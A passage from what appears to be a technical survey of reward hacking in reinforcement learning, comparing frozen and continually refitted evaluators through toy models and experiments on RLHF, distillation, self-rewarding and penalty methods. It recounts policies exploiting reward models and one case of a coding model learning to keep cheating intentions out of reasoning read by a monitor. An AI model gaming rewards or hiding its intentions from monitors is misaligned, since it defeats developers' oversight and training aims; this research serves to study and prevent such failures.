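The discriminator in the music system stayed frozen for long stretches of training, and the policy's chords still became more varied. In theory, though, a GAN generator that trains long enough against a fixed discriminator puts all its output on a few high-scoring points. Which of these happens depends largely on how far the policy or generator moves between the evaluator's updates.

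### A policy that outruns its evaluator

Suppose the policy has a single weight θ, and its true reward is

θ − θ²/2

The true reward peaks at 0.5 when θ = 1. The evaluator is the tangent to the reward curve at the policy's position at the last refit. It gives the correct reward and slope at that point, but overestimates the reward everywhere else by half the squared distance from that point. At each step, the policy moves by 0.1 times the tangent's slope.

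If the policy is a distance d below the optimum at a refit, the slope there is d, so each step covers 0.1d. After m steps the remaining distance is (1 − 0.1m)d, and the evaluator is then refitted there.

| Steps between refits (m) | Distance to the optimum is multiplied by | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | The policy converges |
| 15 | −0.5 | It overshoots, then settles |
| 20 | −1 | It jumps back and forth forever |
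| 25 | −1.5 | It overshoots further each time |

A slightly out-of-date evaluator does no harm here. Refitting it every five steps leaves 50% of the distance after those steps, while refitting it after every step would leave 59%. The old slope is steeper than the current one, so the policy takes larger steps, which happens to help.

If the evaluator is frozen at θ = 0, its score is simply θ:

| Step | θ | Evaluator's score | True reward |
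|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 30 | 3 | 3 | −1.5 |

For the first 10 steps, training against the frozen evaluator moves the policy straight to the optimum. After that, the policy's score rises only because the evaluator is wrong. The score rises by 0.1 at every step, so it can't be used to tell when to stop.

The number of policy steps between refits matters only because it affects how far the policy moves. If the policy's step size were 0.05, the evaluator could go twice as long between refits with the same results. This is why slowing the policy and refitting more often are partly interchangeable.

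The example favors refitting, because each refit gives the exact slope of the true reward. A real reward model scores outputs that can vary in thousands of ways, and its slope may be wrong for some of them even at the policy's current position.

### Why a penalty on drift helps

Developers can also limit the distance directly, by subtracting a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference point. In the example, if they subtract βθ²/2 from the frozen evaluator's score, the policy stops at θ = 1/β. This is the optimum when β = 1, but with β = 0.25 the policy continues to θ = 4, where the true reward is −4. The right β depends on how sharply the true reward curves, which cannot be determined from the frozen evaluator.

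A penalty also makes infrequent refitting safer. If the penalty has β = 1 and measures distance from the policy at the last refit, each 25-step interval between refits multiplies the signed distance to the optimum by 0.07, compared with −1.5 without the penalty. If the penalty always measures distance from the starting policy, the policy settles at θ = 0.5 even with frequent refits, and its true reward is 0.375 instead of the optimal 0.5.

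For language models, the standard objective has the same form. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of log(p/q), where p is a response's probability under the policy and q is its probability under the reference model. A response that has become 100 times more probable contributes log 100, or about 4.6. With β = 0.001, the penalty for that response is less than 0.005, which is very little if a correct answer earns a reward of 1.

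### Frozen reward models in games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of a frozen reward model. The method shows people pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and fits a reward model to their choices. It normally keeps collecting comparisons of new clips as the agent improves. In one ablation, all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, and a program that knew the true reward made the choices instead of people.

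The agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues explain that an agent encounters different situations as it learns, so a reward model fitted to its early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. However, this reward model was trained on agents that had barely started learning, and then frozen. Early Pong clips probably contained few winning shots, so the model might have been poor even before it was out of date.

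Ibarz, Leike and colleagues removed most of this second problem in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They trained agents and reward models together on nine games, using up to 6,800 comparisons spread over each run. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward models, even though a fully trained reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. Its predicted reward rose dramatically while its game score collapsed, the same pattern as in the frozen example. The reward model had learned from a successful agent's whole training run, but the new agent could find behaviour that the first agent had never shown.

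Even when the reward model was updated during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw the true score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. New comparisons could correct the updated model once the exploit became common, so exploitation persisted only with frozen reward models in their experiments.

The new comparisons have to be accurate for this to work. In most of these experiments, a program made them from the true game score. Human judgements worked about as well in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Freezing the reward model caused a severe drop in only three of the nine games, so it does not always lead to exploitation.

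### A frozen and a co-trained discriminator

A more recent comparison used language models. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained smaller models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its written answers. The student is the policy. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output that gives each answer a single score D. Its training loss is

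−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The discriminator therefore learns to score the teacher's answers higher, and reinforcement learning trains the student to raise its own score. No one has to label new answers, because the teacher's answer always counts as the better one.

Both versions began with one pass through the data in which the student learned to reproduce the teacher's answers. They then differed in how the discriminator learned:

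| | Frozen discriminator | Co-trained discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Two passes on the outputs of one fixed student | One pass alongside the student |
| During reinforcement learning | No updates | One update per student update |
| Result | Exploitation after about 300 steps | No sign of exploitation over thousands of steps |

With the frozen discriminator, the student's answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, close to the limit of 1,536. The teacher's answers to test prompts from the same source averaged 329 tokens.

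The lengths of other students' answers suggest how this could have happened. Students that only imitated the teacher averaged about 319 tokens on those prompts, slightly fewer than the teacher. A discriminator trained on such a student could have learned that longer answers are slightly more likely to be the teacher's. That would be correct near 320 tokens, but a policy could exploit it by writing longer and longer answers, just as the policy in the example followed the tangent past the optimum. Chi and colleagues do not test this explanation.

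The frozen discriminator was also trained differently from the co-trained one. It had trained for two full passes against a student that never changed, so its feedback may have been poor from the start, as with the nearly perfect discriminators in Arjovsky and Bottou's experiments. A cleaner test would freeze the co-trained discriminator partway through and let the student continue training. The experiment also has no intermediate schedule, such as refitting every 100 steps, so it does not show how often updates are needed.

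Co-training did not fully stop answers from getting longer. The 14-billion-parameter student's answers averaged 322 tokens before training and 439 afterwards, a third longer than the teacher's. For the main results, Chi and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best quality score among those with answers of acceptable length. This selection cannot explain the large gap between the two training runs, but the final scores partly reflect an outside check on length.

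Continual updates were also not enough if the discriminator started out untrained. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter student, Chi and colleagues left out the warm-up pass for each network in turn. GPT-4o graded the answers:

| Training | Score on prompts like the training data | Average score on three other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Full method | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| No warm-up for the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
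| No warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Without its warm-up, the discriminator gave the student so little useful feedback that the student did no better than with imitation alone. Without the student's warm-up, according to Chi and colleagues, the discriminator could too easily tell the student's answers from the teacher's. The co-trained discriminator's success therefore depended on the two networks starting out well matched, as well as on its updates.

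### A reward model updated with checked answers

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed and updated reward models on mathematics problems. Its reward model takes a question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and estimates whether the response is correct. It was right on 89.42% of a test set of mathematical responses, more than any other model the paper tested on that set.

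One policy trained against this reward model without updating it. Around step 120, its average reward jumped to nearly 1.0, while its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, fell from 58% to below 52%. With the updated reward model, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%.

The updates use pairs of responses. A rule-based program called Math-Verify picks out a response from the current policy that reached the correct answer. A language model then rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the reward model learns to score the original higher. A third policy trained on Math-Verify's verdicts alone, with no learned reward model. The table gives accuracy in percent for two small language models, with averages over five benchmarks:

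| Reward used in training | MATH500, Qwen | Average, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | Average, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.63 | 54.57 | 29.58 | 38.50 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.70 | 29.17 | 20.70 | 24.80 |
| Rules only | 57.55 | 57.48 | 34.20 | 42.19 |
| Updated reward model | 58.05 | 58.02 | 34.88 | 42.69 |

These averages are calculated from the five individual scores, which do not match the paper's own average of 38.91 for the fixed reward model with Qwen. The final MATH500 score of 29.70 with the fixed reward model suggests that accuracy kept falling after the first drop. Both language models ended up far worse than before training.

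The comparison clearly shows that a policy can exploit a fixed reward model that does well on a benchmark. It is weaker evidence that being out of date was the cause, because the updated reward model, unlike the fixed one, also kept receiving new information about which answers were correct. This information came from rules, and adding the updated reward model to those rules improved results by only about half a percentage point over the rules alone. Most of the gain over the fixed reward model therefore did not require a learned evaluator.

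The two reward models also trained on different kinds of examples. The fixed one trained on responses from 11 language models, with each response labelled correct or incorrect. The updated one then also trained on pairs in which a correct response and its altered copy might be almost identical. Such pairs teach a model to focus on the answer instead of the writing style, so they might have made a fixed reward model harder to exploit too. Hong and colleagues do not report a reward model that was trained on these pairs and then frozen.

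The altered responses are not the policy's own exploits, so the updates don't directly lower the score of a trick that the policy has found. The updates also depend on the policy still producing some correct answers, because a question contributes nothing if the program finds no correct answers to it.

The updated reward model's accuracy on the original test set stayed at about 89.7% throughout training. This was hardly better than the fixed model's accuracy, yet the policy did not exploit the updated model in the same way. The test set could not have shown which reward model was safe to train against, because it measures accuracy on a fixed collection of responses and exploitation depends on accuracy on whatever the policy currently writes.

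Both experiments limited policy drift only weakly, using a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. Hong and colleagues' published algorithm also resets the reference model to the current policy at every iteration, so the penalty restrains individual updates but not total drift. A frozen evaluator might have stayed useful for longer with a stronger penalty.

### What a frozen evaluator offers

Freezing the evaluator has advantages that these comparisons do not measure. It gives the policy a stationary goal, which most reinforcement learning algorithms assume. Christiano and colleagues chose their algorithms partly to cope with a reward model that kept changing. For the robot tasks, they also adjusted a bonus for varied behaviour, because a policy that has stopped exploring may not respond when the reward changes.

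A changing reward also makes a critic harder to train. If refitting the reward model shifts every reward, the correct value estimates shift too, even if the policy has not changed, and a critic with a slow target network takes a long time to catch up. Ibarz and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by leaving rewards out of the replay buffer and computing them with the current reward model whenever they reused a transition.

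Scores from a frozen evaluator are also comparable over time. A reward model trained on comparisons predicts that people will prefer response A to response B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same 73% probability as scores of 1 and 0, so refitting the evaluator can shift every score without changing any prediction. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled their rewards every 100,000 steps for this reason. A frozen evaluator's scores don't shift this way, so a rising score always means that the policy is doing better by the same standard, although that standard may be wrong.

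Exploitation can be easier to notice when the evaluator is fixed. In the experiment by Hong and colleagues, the fixed model's scores jumped when the exploitation occurred, while the updated model's scores stayed steady and were little guide to progress. In either case, developers need a separate test of quality to know when to stop training.

Freezing can also protect an evaluator from bad feedback. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies agents that can inflate the rewards they observe by cheating. A reward model that keeps learning from those observations would learn to reward the cheating. Freezing it after an initial training period avoids this, but it worked only where the early data captured the true reward. In a small test environment called Absent Supervisor, the early data did not, and the agent exploited the frozen reward model.

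A frozen evaluator can remain effective when it only corrects another reward. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) used a frozen monitor to adjust the rewards for a language model learning to write code. Exploitation stayed low in all three runs over 720 training steps, and the final models passed more new tests without cheating than models trained without the monitor. Because the monitor did not supply the whole reward, the policy could gain less by exploiting its errors.

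Refitting may not remove every exploit either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found that separate penalties still helped after they retrained their reward model on known exploits.

### When the evaluator drifts with the policy

The case for freezing the evaluator is strongest when updates add no outside information. Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a policy that learn together can converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Experiments in which a language model supplies its own rewards show how this happens.

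In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times. The most common answer became the label, and every response that matched it earned a reward of 1, so the evaluator was always up to date with the policy. On one set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy on other tests rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same point, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem.

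Giving the same answer to every problem earns the highest possible reward, because identical answers always agree with the majority. Training was stable when the labels came from a fixed earlier version of the model instead. The policy could not change those labels, so this strategy no longer maximized the reward.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports the opposite result. It rewards a response according to self-certainty, a measure of how confident a model's predictions are as it writes. When a frozen copy of the original model measured this confidence, the policy began to exploit it around step 100. The policy raised its score by adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer, and its accuracy collapsed. When the current policy measured its own confidence, training remained stable.

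The two results are compatible because the frozen evaluators did different things. In the voting experiment, the frozen model supplied one answer per problem, and the policy could earn the reward only by giving that answer. Fixed labels like these can be wrong, but they give the policy much less to exploit than a model that scores any text the policy writes. The confidence experiment used a frozen model to score text in this way, so the policy could search for text that the model overrated.

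The updated confidence score may also be less safe than that experiment suggests. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested both kinds of self-generated reward in long training runs, always using the current policy. Every model failed in some way except one specialized in mathematics, which stayed stable with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

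Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried a compromise between a frozen and a current evaluator. A slowly averaged copy of the policy answers each problem eight times, and its majority answer becomes the label. The copy follows the policy by Polyak averaging, with τ falling from 0.01 to 0.0001 during training. Unlike a target network in DDPG, it supplies the reward itself. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the individual results:

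| Model and training problems | Labels from the current policy | Labels from the frozen starting model | Labels from the slowly averaged copy | Correct answers as labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 58.6 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 38.8 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO-14k | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DAPO-14k | 35.0 | 36.9 | 39.0 | 40.7 |

The reward from the slowly averaged copy did best of the three self-generated rewards in every row. The comparison with the frozen model is fairly clean, since the only change was to stop updating the copy. The comparison with the current policy is less clean because the votes come from the same responses that are being rewarded.

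A frozen model's labels never improve, and the current policy's labels can change as soon as its answers do. The averaged copy passes on the policy's improvements but delays the effect of any sudden shift towards a single answer. At the start of training, its weights are on average about 100 steps old, so it follows the policy while the policy is improving quickly. By the end, when collapse is more likely, it hardly changes.

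## Whether refitting the evaluator ends exploitation

In the previous section, policies mostly exploited evaluators that had stopped learning. DDPG updates its critic at every training step, so it provides a simple test of whether exploitation happens only because the evaluator is out of date.

### An up-to-date critic that overestimates

Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on Hopper and Walker2d for one million steps and found that its critic's value estimates were clearly too high on both tasks. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared the result with the true value, which they estimated by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes from states in the replay buffer and averaging the discounted returns.

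DDPG's critic overestimates values because the actor moves towards actions that the critic overrates, and bootstrapping then spreads those errors to earlier states. Lag is probably not the main cause, since a critic that trailed an improving policy in the drift model of target networks gave values that were too low.

The environment's rewards give the critic correct information, but they make up only a small part of each training value y. If a policy earns the same reward at every step and γ = 0.99, its value is 100 times that reward, so 1% of y comes from the environment and 99% from the critic's own estimate.

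Fujimoto and colleagues also trained two actors with two critics, and used each critic's estimates to train the other. This reduced overestimation but did not eliminate it. The critics shared a replay buffer and learned from each other, so their errors were not independent. TD3 therefore uses the lower of the two critics' estimates.

### Why training finds the remaining errors

Any evaluator's score can be split into two parts:

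score = true quality + evaluator's error

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy's gradient splits the same way, into a part that improves quality and a part that increases the error. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a policy against a reward model fitted to people's preferences.) The optimizer receives only the sum of the two parts. Once quality becomes hard to improve, most of the policy's further movement will come from increasing any error that is still easy to increase.

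Even a tiny error can have a large effect when the penalty on drift is weak. Under the standard objective for language models, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

p_ref × e^(score/β)

where p_ref is its probability under the reference model. Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses contain a stock phrase that the reward model overrates by 0.005, and all responses are otherwise equally good. With β = 0.001, the phrase multiplies a response's weight by e^5, or about 148, so about 60% of the best policy's responses would contain it.

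Real training may stop well before this point. But only 1% of samples in a test set drawn from the reference model would contain the phrase, so correcting this error or introducing another like it would hardly change the reward model's measured accuracy.

### Retraining on a list of known exploits

Baldo and colleagues tried to repair a reward model after a policy had exploited it. The policy was a language model that replied to patients in counselling conversations. The reward model was trained on about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' preferences. While the reward model was frozen, the scores it gave the policy rose steadily over 200 training steps, but the policy's results on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, rose and then fell. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%.

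Baldo and colleagues built new training data using a list of 20 behaviours that the reward model seemed to encourage. They paired responses that the policy had written during training, matching a response that showed none of these behaviours with one that showed at least one, and labelled the first as better. This produced about 15,000 pairs, which they added to the original data.

The policy also exploited the retrained reward model. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept climbing, and most of the exploits were new. The reward model's test accuracy was 78.48% before retraining and 78.61% after, so it was not a useful warning of exploitation.

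Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model only once before freezing it again, so their experiment does not show what would happen if the updates continued as new exploits appeared.

The new pairs also contained little new information about good counselling, because no psychologist labelled them. A language model checked for the listed behaviours, and the preferred response had to score above the 75th percentile on the old reward model. Retraining could teach the new model to reject known exploits, but the old model's other errors could carry over into the labels.

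### Correcting the reward every five steps

The list of exploits came from Dynalize, a method that Baldo and colleagues designed to correct the reward during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores, looks for suspicious patterns and proposes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

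Dynalize drops a penalty when the sampled responses no longer trigger it. The reward model stays frozen. Baldo and colleagues tested the method on counselling and on short stories, using a different reward model and benchmark for the stories. The late scores are averages over steps 150 to 200.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, late | Stories, best | Stories, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
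| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The penalties raised the late counselling score by 0.45. Stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have gained 0.30, but developers would have needed the outside benchmark to know when to stop.

This favours frequent correction over a single retraining, but it doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. Baldo and colleagues did not vary the five-step interval, and the penalties also added a second language model's judgement.

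Dynalize can penalize a pattern only after it has appeared. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread as quickly as in the ordinary run until a penalty specifically targeted them. The most common behaviours never fully disappeared. At the end of training, the average reply showed just under two of the listed behaviours, compared with more than four without penalties.

A policy may also learn to hide an exploit. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a coding model's written reasoning to detect cheating. The monitor worked well at first, but when the training reward included its verdicts, the model could learn to keep its intentions out of the reasoning while continuing to cheat.

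The timing of corrections can matter as well as their number. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) alternates between training a policy and training the rubrics (lists of criteria) that score it, using the current rewards to decide when to switch. Switching at fixed or random times instead lowered the policy's scores. It also lowered the rubrics' results on a benchmark for evaluators, more than any other change in the comparison did.

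### Several rounds of new preferences

Iterated RLHF refits the reward model repeatedly, using new preference labels each time. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model, and trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. A much larger reward model, with 7 billion weights, supplied the preferences in place of people, and its score also served as the true reward.

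Refitting the evaluator reduced exploitation considerably, but some remained after the fourth round. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at that distance if each round restarted from the original model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

The results depended on which preference data Wolf and colleagues kept and where they restarted the policy:

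| Choice | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Keep all rounds | Highest true reward |
| Preference data | Sample from all rounds, keeping the total size fixed | Slightly better than the newest round alone |
| Preference data | Keep only the newest round | Much better than a single round of RLHF |
| Policy's starting point | Original fine-tuned model | Most reliable |
| Policy's starting point | Part of the way from the last starting point to the last policy | Steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover |
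| Policy's starting point | Last policy | Average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds |

The reward model trained only on the newest data was most closely matched to the latest policy, but it was not the best. Part of the reason is that keeping all four rounds gives four times as much data. But even with the same number of comparisons, sampling from every round did slightly better than using only the newest data.

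Old preference data remain valid for training a reward model, unlike old images, which mislead a discriminator. If one answer was better than another in the first round, it is still better in the fourth. Old comparisons are also useful when the policy restarts from the original model, because it will again produce responses like those from earlier rounds.

Restarting matters because a better reward model cannot easily repair a collapsed policy. A refitted reward model may give an exploit a low score, but if the policy writes almost nothing else, training has few better responses to reinforce. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of continued training partly to this loss of variety. However, each restart discards the previous policy's real improvements along with its exploits.

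These experiments used small models, with 410 million weights in the policy and 70 million in most of the reward models. Reward models with 160 million weights did better, especially when Wolf and colleagues combined several of them. The simulated labels were also more consistent than people's judgements would be, so the results may overstate what refitting can achieve.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also refits the reward model to the current policy, but without collecting new labels. It uses importance weighting, which gives more weight to old examples that the current policy is more likely to produce. The policy reached a higher final reward than with standard training, which stopped improving early. Refitting a reward model to the current policy can therefore help even without new information about what people prefer. But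 weighting cannot provide examples of an exploit that is missing from the old data.

### A perfect fit that still misleads

An evaluator can have no tracking error and still lead the policy away from the intended task. Suppose the policy produces a single number y, whose true reward is

y(4 − y)

The true score of an output y is y(4 − y), which is highest at y = 2, where it equals 4. The evaluator can only score y by multiplying it by a weight w. After every small change to the policy, refitting sets w to 4 − y, which makes the evaluator's score for the current output exactly right.

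If the policy starts at y = 1, the evaluator's slope is 3, so y increases. At the best output, y = 2, the slope is still 2, so y keeps increasing. The slope reaches zero only at y = 4, where the true reward is also zero. Each step raises the score until the next refit lowers it.

More frequent refitting would not help, because this evaluator is already the best of its kind for the current policy. The evaluator needs a constant term as well as a slope, and examples on both sides of y. Its slope would then be 4 − 2y, and the policy would stop at y = 2. Linear critics with unsuitable features have the same problem.

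Gauthier and colleagues call the large-scale version of this failure "alignment collapse". Their theory covers the case that timescale separation aims for, in which the reward model is close to its optimum before each policy update. In one simulation, the policy chose 50 numbers, only three of which affected the true reward. The reward model was linear and took a learning step after every policy step. The policy increasingly exploited the other 47 numbers, and the true reward fell.

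In another simulation, the reward model was a small neural network updated every 15 policy steps. The policy first moved towards the best output, then drifted away. Collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger one could improve the results substantially. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' findings on larger reward models.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that ordinary policy training ignores an important effect, which is that today's responses change tomorrow's reward model. By the time refitting corrects an overrated response, the policy may have moved on to another one. Their remedy lowers a response's reward in advance if the reward model overrates it:

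reward = r − g × (r − U) × s²

Here r is the reward model's score, U is the true reward, s measures how strongly the score depends on the reward model's weights, and g sets the size of the correction. U is unknown in practice, so a second version estimates the error from how the reward model's scores changed between its last two updates. If an update lowered a response's score, the method treats that response as still overrated.

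They tested both versions on a language model with 1 billion weights. A frozen language model supplied the preferences for training the reward model, and another compared the final policies' answers to 817 questions:

| Comparison | Wins for the first method | Wins for the second | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the preference model, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Correction estimated from past updates, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 |
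| Correction using the preference model, against the estimated correction | 446 | 232 | 139 |

All three policies trained with a reward model that kept updating. Giving the policy's training more direct access to the preference model's judgements produced the largest gain. Estimating the errors from past updates helped much less, so even a good prediction of how the reward model would change was a poor substitute for those judgements.

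### When nothing from outside enters

If an evaluator learns only from the policy's own outputs and judgements, updates may strengthen an exploit instead of correcting it. Wang and colleagues warn about shared blind spots, or shortcuts, and cite as evidence *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which one language model learned both to answer questions and to score its own answers.

The model learned from three kinds of task. It solved problems with checkable answers, answered open-ended questions that it then scored itself, and ranked existing responses whose correct order was known from preference data. Lu and colleagues tested how well different versions could judge responses on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models:

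| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.22 |
| Checkable problems and self-scored questions | 62.39 |
| Preference data and self-scored questions | 84.70 |
| Preference data and checkable problems | 85.15 |
| Separate reward model of the same kind, preference data only | 83.55 |

Without preference data, the model remained a poor judge, which supports the need for outside information. This result doesn't show a collapse into shared shortcuts, because the model's judgement was still about five points better than before training, and Lu and colleagues do not report the quality of the answers this version wrote. The paper shows that self-scoring failed to produce a good evaluator, a narrower result than the one in the survey.

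The majority-voting experiment by Shafayat and colleagues gives more direct evidence. The model ended up giving the same answer to nearly every problem, and lag could not have caused this because the labels always came from the current policy.

Suppose the answer "0" wins the vote on one problem and narrowly loses on another, with 30% of the votes against 33%. Rewarding "0" on the first problem also makes it slightly more likely on the second, because the same weights produce both answers. That may be enough for "0" to win the second vote too, and then it is rewarded on both problems. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis in which this feedback leads the model to give the same answer to every question. It proposes blocking the gradient on the answer, so training changes only the reasoning that leads to it.

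*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also attributes the collapse to this link between problems. It analyzes one problem in isolation, then connects many through a shared parameter, and tests the predictions in simulations and a small language model. Through this link, an error that begins on a few hard problems can spread to easy ones, and analyses of a single problem cannot show this.

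A policy can also develop shared shortcuts with something other than an evaluator. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) studies agents that learn alongside a bank of written skills. The policy can learn to rely on the wording of the skills, so its performance drops when someone rewrites them without changing their meaning. A similar test could help with evaluators. If rewording a response changes its score a lot, the policy may have learned to exploit the wording.

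A model can exploit an evaluator without being trained. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), when one model repeatedly revises its output in response to another model's evaluations, the scores can keep rising while the true quality falls. The revising model's weights stay fixed, but its context contains the earlier feedback, so it can still adapt to the evaluator's errors.

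### Where the corrections come from

An evaluator is recent if it has learned from the current policy's outputs, and correct if its scores agree with the intended task. Updating it on those outputs makes it recent, but whether it also becomes more correct depends on where the labels come from.

| Evaluator | Updates | Source of outside information | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic in DDPG or TD3 | Every step | Rewards from the environment | Covers only actions that the actor has tried |
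| Co-trained discriminator (Chi and colleagues) | Every policy update | Answers written by a teacher model | Rewards resemblance to the teacher, including its mistakes |
| Updated reward model (Hong and colleagues) | Every step | Rules that check answers | Needs problems with known answers |
| Iterated reward model (Wolf and colleagues) | Between rounds | New preferences, simulated by a larger model | Labels are costly if people supply them |
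| Frozen reward model with changing penalties (Baldo and colleagues) | Penalties every five steps | Criticism from another language model | Finds only patterns that have already appeared |
| Self-scoring model (Lu and colleagues) | Every step | Existing preference data and checkable problems | The preferences are not about the policy's own responses |
| Majority vote (Shafayat and colleagues) | Every step | None | Rewards agreement, whether right or wrong |

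Incomplete outside information can still be useful. The rule checker that Hong and colleagues used recognized only 63% of the correct answers in a test, but 96% of the answers it accepted were correct. Using it to choose correct examples for the reward model therefore lost some training data but introduced few wrong labels. They also used it to check that the altered copies were wrong. This was less reliable because the rules reject many correct answers, but a language model had already rewritten each copy to end in a wrong answer.

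Teacher texts are easier to obtain than grades, because a teacher can answer every new question without anyone grading the student's answer. However, they set resemblance to the teacher as the goal. Even a discriminator that perfectly separates the teacher's answers from the student's can still penalize the student for correcting the teacher's mistake. Continual updates make it better at detecting differences from the teacher, whether or not those differences are faults.

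Preferences come closest to the intended goal in open-ended tasks, but their accuracy matters more than their age. Lu and colleagues used preference data that were fixed before training and described responses the policy had not written. Replacing the checkable problems with these data still raised the self-scoring model's RewardBench score from 62.39 to 84.70. In both versions, the model also scored its own latest answers after a 100-step warm-up.
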